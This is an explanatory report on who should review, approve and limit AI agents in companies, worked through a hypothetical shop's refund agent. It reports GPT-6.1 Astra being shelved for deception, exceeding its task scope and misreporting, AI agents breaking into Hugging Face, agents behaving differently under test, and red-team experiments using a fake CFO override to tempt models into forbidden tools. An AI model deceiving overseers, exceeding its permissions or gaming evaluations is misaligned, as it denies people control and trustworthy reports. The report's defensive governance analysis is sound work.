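Suppose *C* is $10,000 and *E* is $5,000 for the shop. If the fix costs twice as much at release, early discovery saves $5,000, and early involvement loses money even if the specialist is certain to find a fault. If the fix costs ten times as much, early discovery saves $45,000, and early involvement pays once *q* is above about 22%. So the decision depends heavily on whether parts of the agent's design are hard to change later.

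Suppose instead that the reviewer at release would have let the fault through, perhaps to meet the launch date, and that it then made a full day of refunds wrong, at a cost of $32,000. Early discovery would save $37,000 even with the cheaper repair, so early involvement pays for itself once *q* is above about 27%.

These inputs are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate *q*. *C* is also uncertain. If Bain's bank did deliver faster, *C* was small or even negative there. But Bain says that most legal, risk and compliance teams have too few staff to join every product team. If the shop's two reviewers spent their mornings in design meetings, the queue for release approval would grow faster.

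### GPT-6.1 Astra: a late check that worked

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done. An agent with both faults might issue an unauthorised refund and then leave it out of its report.

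Stopping the release held back a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). What made the model useful was also closely related to what made it dangerous. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

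OpenAI develops models, and its safety researchers aren't a risk function in the usual corporate sense, but the decision resembles a release approval. It kept a model with known faults from reaching customers, although nobody can say how much harm the model would have done. The decision shows that a company can enforce a safety standard against its own commercial interest, but doing so requires its leaders' support. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation.

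OpenAI's late discovery of the faults doesn't prove that its safety staff were involved late, or that an earlier review would have saved it the cost of finishing a model it couldn't release. The faults may have become measurable only when training was nearly complete, in which case safety staff could have followed the project from its first day and still not found them sooner. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, so the check before release may not have been the first. To judge whether an earlier review would have saved money, an outsider would have to know when the faults first became detectable and how much it would have cost to correct them then.

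The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, looks like a useful comparison. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A check during development therefore led to a release within four weeks, while a check just before release led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor, seven weeks later.

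However, the hazards were different. A developer can contain a model that is good at hacking, for example by blocking dangerous requests, but a tendency to deceive is harder to contain. The earlier checks also took time and computing. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from scored attempts, for models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%. OpenAI took these measures partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, so the pause and extra computing weren't entirely due to reviewing GPT-6 Astra early.

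### Early reviewers know least

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that applies to any early review. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A risk specialist at the shop's first design meeting hasn't seen the agent handle any complaints, so they might spend weeks on imagined attacks and never think of an honest customer who complains twice.

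Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, which suits agents well. The specialist can ask for narrow access, full logs, a contract the shop can leave and a tested off switch without having to predict which failure will occur or list every action the agent might take. These measures help with most failures, including ones nobody has thought of.

A company can also learn about an agent before it depends on it. Bain recommends starting with synthetic data, then running the agent alongside people, then trying it with a small group before a wider release. These steps weaken the dilemma but don't remove it, because small trials miss rare faults. If the shop's pilot handles 20 refunds a day for two weeks, a fault that affects one refund in 1,000 has a 76% chance of not appearing during the pilot. At 400 refunds a day, the same fault would appear about every two and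 a half days.

### Early approval goes stale

An agent may change so much between design and release that an approval given at the design stage no longer applies to it. Engineers rewrite the instructions, connect new data and add tools, and the vendor may replace the model. A newer model can be worse in the respects a reviewer cares about, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. An old approval can even do harm if the person checking the release sees it and looks less carefully.

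This is a good objection to treating approval as a single event, but a weaker one to involving risk staff early. The shop can write down what the approval assumed (the model version, the tools, the refund limit and the daily volume) and review the agent again when any of these changes. Some early work also stays useful after the model changes, such as a limit in the payment system that blocks any refund above $200, whichever model requests it.

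### Review can stop useful projects

The objection that review can stop useful projects is harder to answer, because the losses don't show up in incident reports. People blame a risk specialist who approved an agent that failed, but rarely one who blocked an agent that would have worked. If the refund agent would save the shop $300 a day in staff time, blocking it needlessly for six months costs about $55,000.

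The consultancies disagree about how often this happens. Bain describes risk teams that become defensive when their only role is final approval, so projects stall. Isenberg describes committees in which "often nothing gets denied." Both accounts are impressions from consulting work, and each may be right about different companies. They don't show whether the typical review is too strict or too lenient.

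Earlier involvement could make this problem better or worse. A refusal during design wastes less work than one at release, but the reviewer also has less information and may reject a project that a month of testing would have shown to be sound. The best solution is to have early reviewers set conditions for a trial instead of approving or rejecting the whole project. The shop could let the agent pay up to 20 refunds a day of at most $20 each, which limits refund losses to $400 a day, and decide on wider use once it has results. Refusing a project outright at the design stage makes sense mainly when even a small trial could do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database.

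## Who decides: builders, risk staff and auditors

Conditions on a trial are worth little unless someone has the authority to enforce them. For each decision about an agent, a company has to settle who proposes it, who challenges the proposal, who can refuse it and who accepts the residual risk. The online shop could divide these roles as follows:

| Stage | Proposes | Challenges | Can refuse | Accepts the residual risk |
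|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Head of customer service | Risk and compliance staff | Chief executive | Head of customer service |
| Design | Engineers | Security and compliance staff | Head of risk | Head of customer service |
| Testing and trial | Engineers | A risk reviewer who didn't help with the design | Head of risk | Head of customer service, up to the trial's loss limit |
| Release | Head of customer service | The same reviewer | Head of risk | Head of customer service, or the chief executive for larger risks |
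| Operation and changes | Engineers | The same reviewer, for changes to the model, tools or limits | Head of risk; the engineer on duty can also pause the agent | As at release |
| Retirement | Head of customer service | Security staff, who check that the agent's access is gone | Head of risk, while any access remains | Head of customer service |

The head of customer service accepts most of the risk because that department gets the savings and deals with the customers when the agent makes a mistake. But that authority needs a limit. If the limit is a loss of $10,000 on the worst day, the chief executive has to accept the risk of the unrestricted agent, since a full day of wrong refunds would cost $32,000. Alternatively, the engineers could cap the agent's payments at $10,000 a day, which would keep the decision in customer service but leave about 275 of the day's 400 refunds to staff.

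Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suggest that finance should own the limit on financial losses, the security or privacy office the limit on data exposure, and compliance the limit on rule-breaking. No single department can trade one limit against another, so a risk committee or the board makes that choice. The head of customer service could therefore accept a few more wrong refunds within the finance limit, but couldn't give the agent access to customers' full payment histories to catch more fraud.

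Refusals should also be open to appeal, because the savings lost by blocking a useful agent are easy to overlook. If the head of risk blocks the release, the head of customer service can appeal to the chief executive, who may overrule the refusal in writing and report it to the board.

Internal audit is not in the table because auditors who approved a release would later have to audit their own decision. Their job is to check afterwards whether the head of risk saw the test results and whether anyone raised the refund limit without a review.

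### Advising on a control and owning it

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, has published how it divides duties for three agents that together draft sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, the "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the application and remains accountable for its responsible use. An in-house team called the AI Factory designs, builds and monitors the application, and manages model changes. The technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls such as access rights. The staff who use the drafts review and approve them.

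The case study doesn't name anyone who can refuse a release or accept the residual risk, though PwC's wider governance rules may do so. Advice alone may be enough for a drafting tool, because a specialist checks each draft before anyone relies on it. It may not be enough for the refund agent, which can pay the wrong customer before anyone checks.

Advising on a control means recommending it, while owning it means building it, keeping it working and answering for it when it fails. Suppose a risk specialist recommends that the payment system block any refund above $200. The payments engineer who owns the block tests it, gets the alert if it stops working and repairs it. If the specialist owned the block instead, they would be judging their own work at the next review, and the engineers could treat overpayments as the risk team's problem.

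Risk staff can also make a control a condition of release without owning it. In the shop's table, the specialist requires the block to work before the agent goes live, and the engineer decides how to build it.

Whoever owns a control needs the authority to use it. Iyer describes an "authority gap", in which an alert fires but nobody is authorized to roll the system back. If at midnight the refund agent starts paying every customer twice, and the engineer on duty has to wait eight hours for permission to pause it, the shop loses about $10,700 at the usual pace of refunds.

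In Iyer's model of a team that runs agents, 5 of 15 failure scenarios were poorly covered. Naming owners for three neglected areas fixed the coverage of all five without adding any alarms. Those areas were what each tool actually does, what a chain of actions adds up to, and what happens when another team relies on the agent's output. The result depends on Iyer's assumption that such teams lack these owners today. Three senior engineering managers recognised nearly all the scenarios, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't show how common the gap is.

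A company answers to its customers however it divides duties internally. Iyer cites a 2024 case about a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

### How banks manage model risk

Banks have long divided decisions like these, because they rely on statistical models for lending and trading. Their method is called model risk management. US regulators set out the standard version in 2011, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it in April 2026 but kept its main parts.

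When a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default, it enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. It then judges the model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it, and examines more important models more closely. Validators check whether the design and data make sense, usually before the bank first uses the model. They also compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may adjust or rebuild it. The bank keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change.

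All of this depends on what regulators call effective challenge, which means that the people who question a model have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Internal auditors check that the process is rigorous, but they generally don't repeat the validation.

### Why agents break the method

Validation is useful only while the bank still runs the model its validators examined. A loan model does the same calculation on the same kinds of input until somebody changes it. An agent's instructions, tools and model can all change after approval, and *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that this can happen without any event that would normally trigger a review. An agent that passes work to other agents also depends on those agents still working properly.

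Even an unchanged agent is harder to validate than a loan model, because its behaviour varies between runs. Its outcomes are also less clear. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but the shop may never learn that a customer lied about a broken kettle. Nagaraj and Lee add that an agent may detect a test and behave differently during it, a problem banks never had with older models.

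Reviewing an agent again after each change works only if someone notices the change, so Iyer recommends looking for changes instead of waiting for people to record them. The shop could run the same 200 past complaints through a test copy of the agent every night. With an error rate of 1%, two wrong decisions would be normal, but ten would be a reason to call the risk reviewer.

### The April 2026 guidance leaves agents out

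Banks won't find solutions to these problems in SR 26-2, the guidance that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain in scope, so if an agent uses a bank's loan model as a tool, the guidance applies to the loan model but not to the agent.

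Even if the guidance had covered agents, it would not have been binding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to banks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. Both are right, because a bank still has to manage the risk but has no agreed standard for showing that it has done so. The agencies said they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2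 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out of the guidance, which defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. An agent that issues a refund is taking an action, and rules designed for estimates might have led banks to measure the wrong things. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post written with the help of an AI model, suggests that in the meantime a bank should set its own standards, test against them and be ready to show the results to an informed outsider. That is sensible, but the bank could set low standards, so someone other than the builders should approve them.

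### What banks were doing in late 2026

It is hard to tell how far banks had gone with agents by late 2026. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn that there is no clear definition of adoption or way to measure its returns, so readers should take banks' claims with "a pinch of salt".

In May, IMDA published one of the better-documented examples, a cautious deployment at Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. The bank uses agents to read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit or about accepting a customer. Staff check the extracted figures and approve the final memo.

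Commentators and regulators were still working out who should control agents that do more than this. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advised banks to decide how much to delegate, what happens when agents make errors and who can intervene. Mannix (2026) argued in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that risk managers need a more adversarial approach to generative AI. Cheng (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Hong Kong's banking regulator launched Project SAGE in November while exploring safeguards for autonomous financial transactions.

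Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed that regulator's latest paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. One likely reason is staffing. If only two people at a bank understand agents and both help build them, nobody is left to review the work independently.

### Should risk staff join product teams?

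Companies with few specialists have to decide where to place them. Specialists in product teams hear about plans before anyone writes them down. At the shop, an embedded specialist would hear about the administrator's account on the day the engineers suggested it. Embedded specialists can also settle questions in five minutes that might wait a week in a review queue.

Embedding a specialist with the builders makes the specialist less independent. After three months in design meetings, they would be reviewing choices they had helped to make. If the product manager also wrote their appraisal, a refusal could damage their career. *Agent Risk Management* observes that builders usually believe their agent is reasonable, because they understand its constraints and trade-offs. An embedded specialist gains the same understanding and probably some of the same confidence.

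Both sides can find support in SR 26-2. The agencies want challengers to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but they also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation's structure. These statements are compatible. Independence is valuable because it makes a rigorous review more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one, since a separate department might read only summaries. Nagaraj and Lee argue that reviewers need independence from the team that deploys the agent and the authority to block deployment. Neither they nor the agencies offer data comparing embedded reviewers with separate ones.

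A good compromise is to embed an adviser in the team and let someone else approve the release. The adviser attends the design meetings but reports to the head of risk, who writes their appraisal. A second specialist reviews the finished agent for the head of risk. This specialist should write down at the start of the project what would lead to a refusal. Otherwise the team might follow the adviser's recommendations for three months and then face an objection nobody had mentioned.

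This compromise takes more specialist time than a single review at the end because two specialists have to learn about each agent. If the adviser spends a day a week on an agent for 12 weeks and the second specialist spends three days, the total is 15 days. A single review might take five. At those rates, one specialist's working year of 220 days would cover 44 agents with single reviews, but fewer than 15 under the compromise.

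The benefit depends on whether the second specialist examines the design independently. Suppose the adviser catches 60% of serious design faults and the second specialist catches half of the rest. Together they miss 20%. If the second specialist only reads the adviser's summary, the two may still miss nearly 40%, and the extra three days add little beyond a second sign-off. The shop should therefore use this arrangement only for agents that can move money or do something irreversible. One reviewer is enough for an agent that only summarises complaints.

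### Central and delegated approval

If one central team approves every agent, it can apply the same standard throughout the company, but agents may have to wait for review. Under delegated approval, departments approve their own agents within limits that the central team sets. This is faster, and the people deciding know the work better, but they may be less strict because they want the agent.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, combines the two approaches. According to IMDA, MSD rates agents on five levels by factors such as what they can do, which data they use and how closely people oversee them. Lower-level agents go through a lightweight process, mid-level agents through an established impact assessment, and higher-level agents through a company-wide architecture review. MSD is adding software to enforce its policies while agents run, which it wants in place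 before it allows the most autonomous ones. The case study describes this design but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the lightweight process approves agents it shouldn't.

Sorting agents by level gives teams a reason to understate the risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the business owner score an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and that the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign the score. On their scale, an agent that only makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can change a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The shop's head of customer service might give the refund agent a 5 because staff used to approve its proposals. The countersigner should notice that the agent now pays customers directly.

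Departments also can't see how their risks add up. If 30 departments each approve an agent with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 on any given day, the company loses an average of $300 a day. If the failures are independent, more than three agents will fail on the same day only about once in 12 years. But if all 30 agents use the same model and a bad update makes them fail together, the company loses $30,000 in a single day about once every 100 days, even though the average loss is the same. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company can't set its overall limit as if its agents were independent. The central team therefore has to set that limit, even if departments approve the individual agents.

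### Why the inventory comes first

The central team can't add up the risks of agents it doesn't know about, or send those agents to the right approver. When a vendor changes a model, somebody also has to find out which agents use it and who will test them again. A company should therefore build an inventory, with a named owner for every agent, before it designs levels and committees.

The refund agent's inventory entry would record its owner, purpose, model version, tools and refund limit, the conditions of its last approval, and the people who may pause it. Nagaraj and Lee would also list shared components, such as instruction templates and tool definitions, because changing one can affect many agents. SR 26-2 describes inventories that include models still under development. Doing the same for agents would let risk staff find a project before its release.

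IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the best choice, because a department leaves no particular person responsible for answering an urgent call, and a supervising agent needs an owner of its own. When an owner leaves the company, someone else should take over the agent's entry before the departing owner's account closes.

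An inventory that staff fill in by hand will miss some agents. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities and permissions from one central system. If a shop issues payment credentials only to agents in its inventory, an unlisted agent can't pay refunds unless someone gives it other credentials.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that scans for new agents and stops any agent from running unless an inventory marks it as validated. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the software blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees that result, so the simulation doesn't show that the system would help a real company.

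Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. In the same simulation, when the monitor for changes in agents' reasoning was calibrated in a common way, it flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this with a better calibration, but a real company might not get the calibration right at first. If a false alarm stopped the refund agent, up to 400 customers a day would wait for staff to handle their refunds. The inventory should therefore also name someone other than the agent's owner who can restart it after a false alarm.

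## Setting an agent's permissions before release

Someone has to choose the refund agent's tools and limits before the inventory can record them. The shop should first ask whether it needs an agent at all. If it does, it should work out how likely mistakes are and how bad they would be, set limits, test them, and widen the agent's use gradually.

### Whether the task needs an agent

IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are more cautious. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether to cut back or drop a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

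Some of the shop's refunds don't need an agent. If the carrier's records show that a parcel never arrived, a few lines of ordinary code can refund the order the same way every time. If this covers 100 of the 400 daily refunds, that leaves 300 where the agent is useful because customers describe problems, such as a dented kettle, in their own words.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises small and medium-sized companies, sorts uses into assist, pilot, automate and avoid. It lists ticket routing under "automate" and autonomous payment under "avoid", so by its rule the refund agent should only propose refunds. That is a sensible default, but "payment" is too broad. A $20 refund to the card used for the order is much less risky than a $20,000 transfer to a new supplier, and the shop can build a payment tool that allows only refunds of the first kind.

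### What makes a mistake worse or more likely

IMDA lists five factors that make a mistake more harmful: a field with little tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, a wide scope of action, and actions that are hard to reverse. Another five make a mistake more likely: autonomy, a complex task, exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and a complex overall system. External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

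The refund agent moves money, which raises the impact of a mistake, and reads text written by strangers, which raises the likelihood of one. Reviewers can also use the factors to find ways to reduce the risk. Letting the agent open only the complaining customer's orders limits the data a mistake can expose, and making it follow a fixed procedure gives it fewer chances to go wrong. But IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

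### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used a simple version of this assessment for its own IT help desk, in a case study that IMDA published. Before its agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers:

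| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
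| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people handle these tickets |

The agent replaced the company's old ticketing software within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos put the tickets in the right tiers.

Requests for access to sensitive systems would probably fit better in the second tier. An engineer can withdraw access in a minute, but the employee will still know what they have already read. The user who confirms the agent's proposal also made the request, so confirmation catches misunderstandings but not requests the company should refuse.

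The refund shop could use the same three tiers. The agent would pay refunds of up to $100 itself and propose larger ones to staff. It would neither send nor propose refunds to a different card or bank account, which is what a fraudster would ask for.

### Two frameworks that can disagree

A more formal method is the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework, which GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, helped develop. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the framework. A team lists what its agent can do, looks up the matching risks in a register, and scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets minimum scores for impact and likelihood, and the team must find controls for every risk that reaches both.

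In one worked example, a hypothetical research agent starts with 38 possible risks. Its company sets minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls to adopt or adapt. A hypothetical coding agent starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain, partly because its company sets a lower minimum for likelihood.

The other ARC, from Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), scores the whole agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, however low the other scores are. In their example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in the high-risk tier because it may handle regulated data.

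TrustX and GovTech's framework could lead to different conclusions about the refund agent. Under TrustX, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority and is therefore high risk, and a $20 limit might not change that. A team using GovTech's framework might give a wrong $20 refund an impact score of 2 and decide that it needs no specific control.

A more serious weakness of GovTech's method is that it can leave out rare disasters. If the shop scores a runaway series of refunds 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, the risk falls below the likelihood minimum and drops off the list. The framework's baseline controls, which apply to every system, might still cover it, but the shop shouldn't rely on that.

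TrustX separates agents poorly. An agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and of the seven example profiles, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. One of the medium-risk agents makes purchases and payments, yet Liu and colleagues score it 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3 would have moved it to the high tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and this example suggests that even they can apply their rubric inconsistently.

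Neither paper tests whether its scores predict failures. The shop could use TrustX's rule to decide which agents need a full review, because under that rule low scores can't cancel out a severe one. It could use GovTech's register to choose the controls. It should also keep any risk with an impact of 5 on the list, however unlikely.

### Expected loss

Scores don't show whether a control is worth its cost. For that, the shop can estimate the expected daily loss:

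Expected daily loss = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *N* is the number of actions the agent takes in a day, *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that checks intercept before they take effect, and *L* is the average loss from each one that gets through. If the refund agent takes 400 actions a day, 1% are harmful, checks intercept 70% of those and each of the rest costs $80, the shop loses

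400 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) × $80 = $96 a day

or about $35,000 a year. Different controls change different terms. Moving the 100 lost-parcel refunds to ordinary code cuts *N* to 300 and the loss to $72 a day. A better model lowers *p*, an approval step raises *d*, and a smaller maximum refund lowers *L*.

*d* is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on how carefully people check. If staff grow used to approving refunds and catch only 40% of the harmful ones, the loss doubles to $192 a day.

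### Why the average misleads

The formula assumes that errors happen a few at a time. But a software fault could erase the agent's record of which refunds it has paid, causing it to process the same list of orders repeatedly. The formula doesn't limit the agent to 400 refunds a day. At one $80 refund a second, the shop would lose $288,000 in an hour.

If this happens for one hour every ten years, it adds only about $79 a day to the average loss, which is less than the agent's ordinary errors add. But the loss from that one hour might put a small shop out of business.

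Only a hard limit that software outside the model enforces can cap the losses from such a fault. If the payment system accepts at most 50 refunds an hour from the agent, each of at most $100, the shop can't lose more than $5,000 an hour in refunds. The agent averages about 17 refunds an hour over a full day, so the limit leaves room for busy periods.

An hourly limit still allows large losses over a weekend. After two hours, losses from the fault would reach $10,000, the largest worst-day loss that the head of customer service may accept. The shop therefore also needs either a daily limit or someone who can always pause the agent within two hours. It needs a limit on the total paid for each order too, or the agent could get around the $100 maximum by paying $90 twice.

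In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts and calls its tools, and compare them to the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets. They warn that the thresholds are difficult to choose. If an agent is limited to 50 complaints an hour and a bad batch of kettles brings 80 valid ones, 30 customers will have to wait or go to staff. A named person, not the agent, should be able to raise the limit for a few hours.

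Limits on refunds don't prevent other harm. The agent could still send thousands of wrong emails or read every customer's address, so the shop also needs hourly limits on those actions. These limits are separate from any limit on what the agent spends on its own tool calls.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, a shop could give its refund agent a tool that accepts only an order number and a reason. Ordinary code would then look up what the customer paid, check for earlier refunds and return the money to the original card. This is safer than giving the agent a general payment tool and telling it to pay only refunds, because the model can still refund the wrong order but can't choose the amount or the account.

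The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only at first deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

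Permissions that expire reduce this risk. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, runs a payroll agent whose authority lasts for one monthly cycle. The human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything else. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so an attacker who tricked it couldn't extract the real data. The shop could similarly have the refund agent's access expire every three months unless the agent's owner renews it.

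An agent that has both a weak and a powerful tool may choose the powerful one even when the weak one would be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to try low-privilege tools first and to seek more access only as a last resort. This training could help an agent that sometimes needs a powerful tool, but the refund agent never needs one, so the shop should leave it out.

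### Reversibility and separate environments

A deployer can often make an action easier to reverse. If the shop holds each refund for two hours before paying it, staff can cancel a bad batch. Most customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days anyway. Railway's 48-hour undo works on the same principle. A sent email can't be undone, but the shop could delay sending it until the refund goes through.

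The agent also needs a test environment that can't affect live data, which the agents at PocketOS and Replit lacked. The shop's test agent should have invented customers and its own credentials, which the live payment system rejects. IMDA advises making the test environment as realistic as possible, while weighing realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world.

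### Why a system limit is stronger than an instruction

Writing "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions is much quicker than changing the payment system, but the model may not follow the instruction. Experiments show how often that can happen.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. In one, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and tells a data-analysis agent to override its access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 49% to 69% of tasks. With instructions that listed every permitted tool and banned the rest, they chose one in 4% to 37%. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list of tools before the model saw it, the models never chose one.

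The zero result follows from the design, because a model can't select a tool that has been removed, and a second check blocks any call that names one anyway. The other figures come from hostile tasks given to two small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they are weak evidence of how often current models break rules in ordinary work. With tools removed, one model completed 82% of legitimate requests, up from 78% with instructions alone, while another model's rate fell from 61% to 49%.

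System limits can also catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service, where the booking tools would carry out changes that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final booking records were wrong but no tool reported an error. They then added four fixed checks that compared each proposed change with the booking record and blocked those that broke a rule. The model's success rate rose from 30% to 42%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Blocking changes could raise the success rate because the agent received the reason and could try something else.

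The checks varied in quality. One, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another was right only 5% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61% to 72%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. Because some checks can be wrong so often, the shop should measure how often each one blocks a valid refund before relying on it.

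It should also decide what happens when a check fails. In the airline experiment, the change went ahead anyway. For payments, blocking the action is safer, and IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails.

An agent sometimes breaks a rule because it lacks the facts needed to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding company rules to the agents' instructions cut violations from 286 of 300 risky runs to 122, but the agents still couldn't see some of the facts they needed. A check in the payment system can look up such facts, for example whether the shop has already refunded an order.

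Instructions are still necessary, because the shop can't write a fixed rule for whether a customer's story about a kettle is plausible. An $80 refund for a false complaint is within every limit described here. The shop should use instructions to improve the agent's decisions and system limits to contain the damage from bad ones.

### Agents whose actions nobody can list

The refund agent has only a few tools, so a reviewer can consider what each might do. A general-purpose office assistant with email, a browser and a file system is much harder to assess. Reid and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment requires a full list of the agent's activities before release, which nobody can write for such an assistant. They report that many agents never get beyond experiments as a result, but they don't say how many.

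The usual solution is to narrow the agent until a reviewer can list everything it can do. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. This works well when the company knows which tasks it wants done, but it gives up much of a general assistant's ability to handle tasks nobody planned for, which is the reason for buying one.

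The reviewer can approve limits instead of activities. They then have to predict only the worst the assistant could do with its access, not what it will do. The shop might let it read shared files but not customer records, and draft emails but not send them outside the company. It would have no payment credentials, and it would work on an isolated computer that engineers can restore from a backup.

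Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Reading confidential files and browsing the web may each be acceptable alone, but an agent that can do both could send a confidential figure to a stranger by including it in a web address. Khoo and colleagues count such combinations among the common risks that remain after controls are applied. Ten permissions make only 45 pairs, so a reviewer can check every pair in an afternoon, though some dangers arise only when an agent has three or more permissions.

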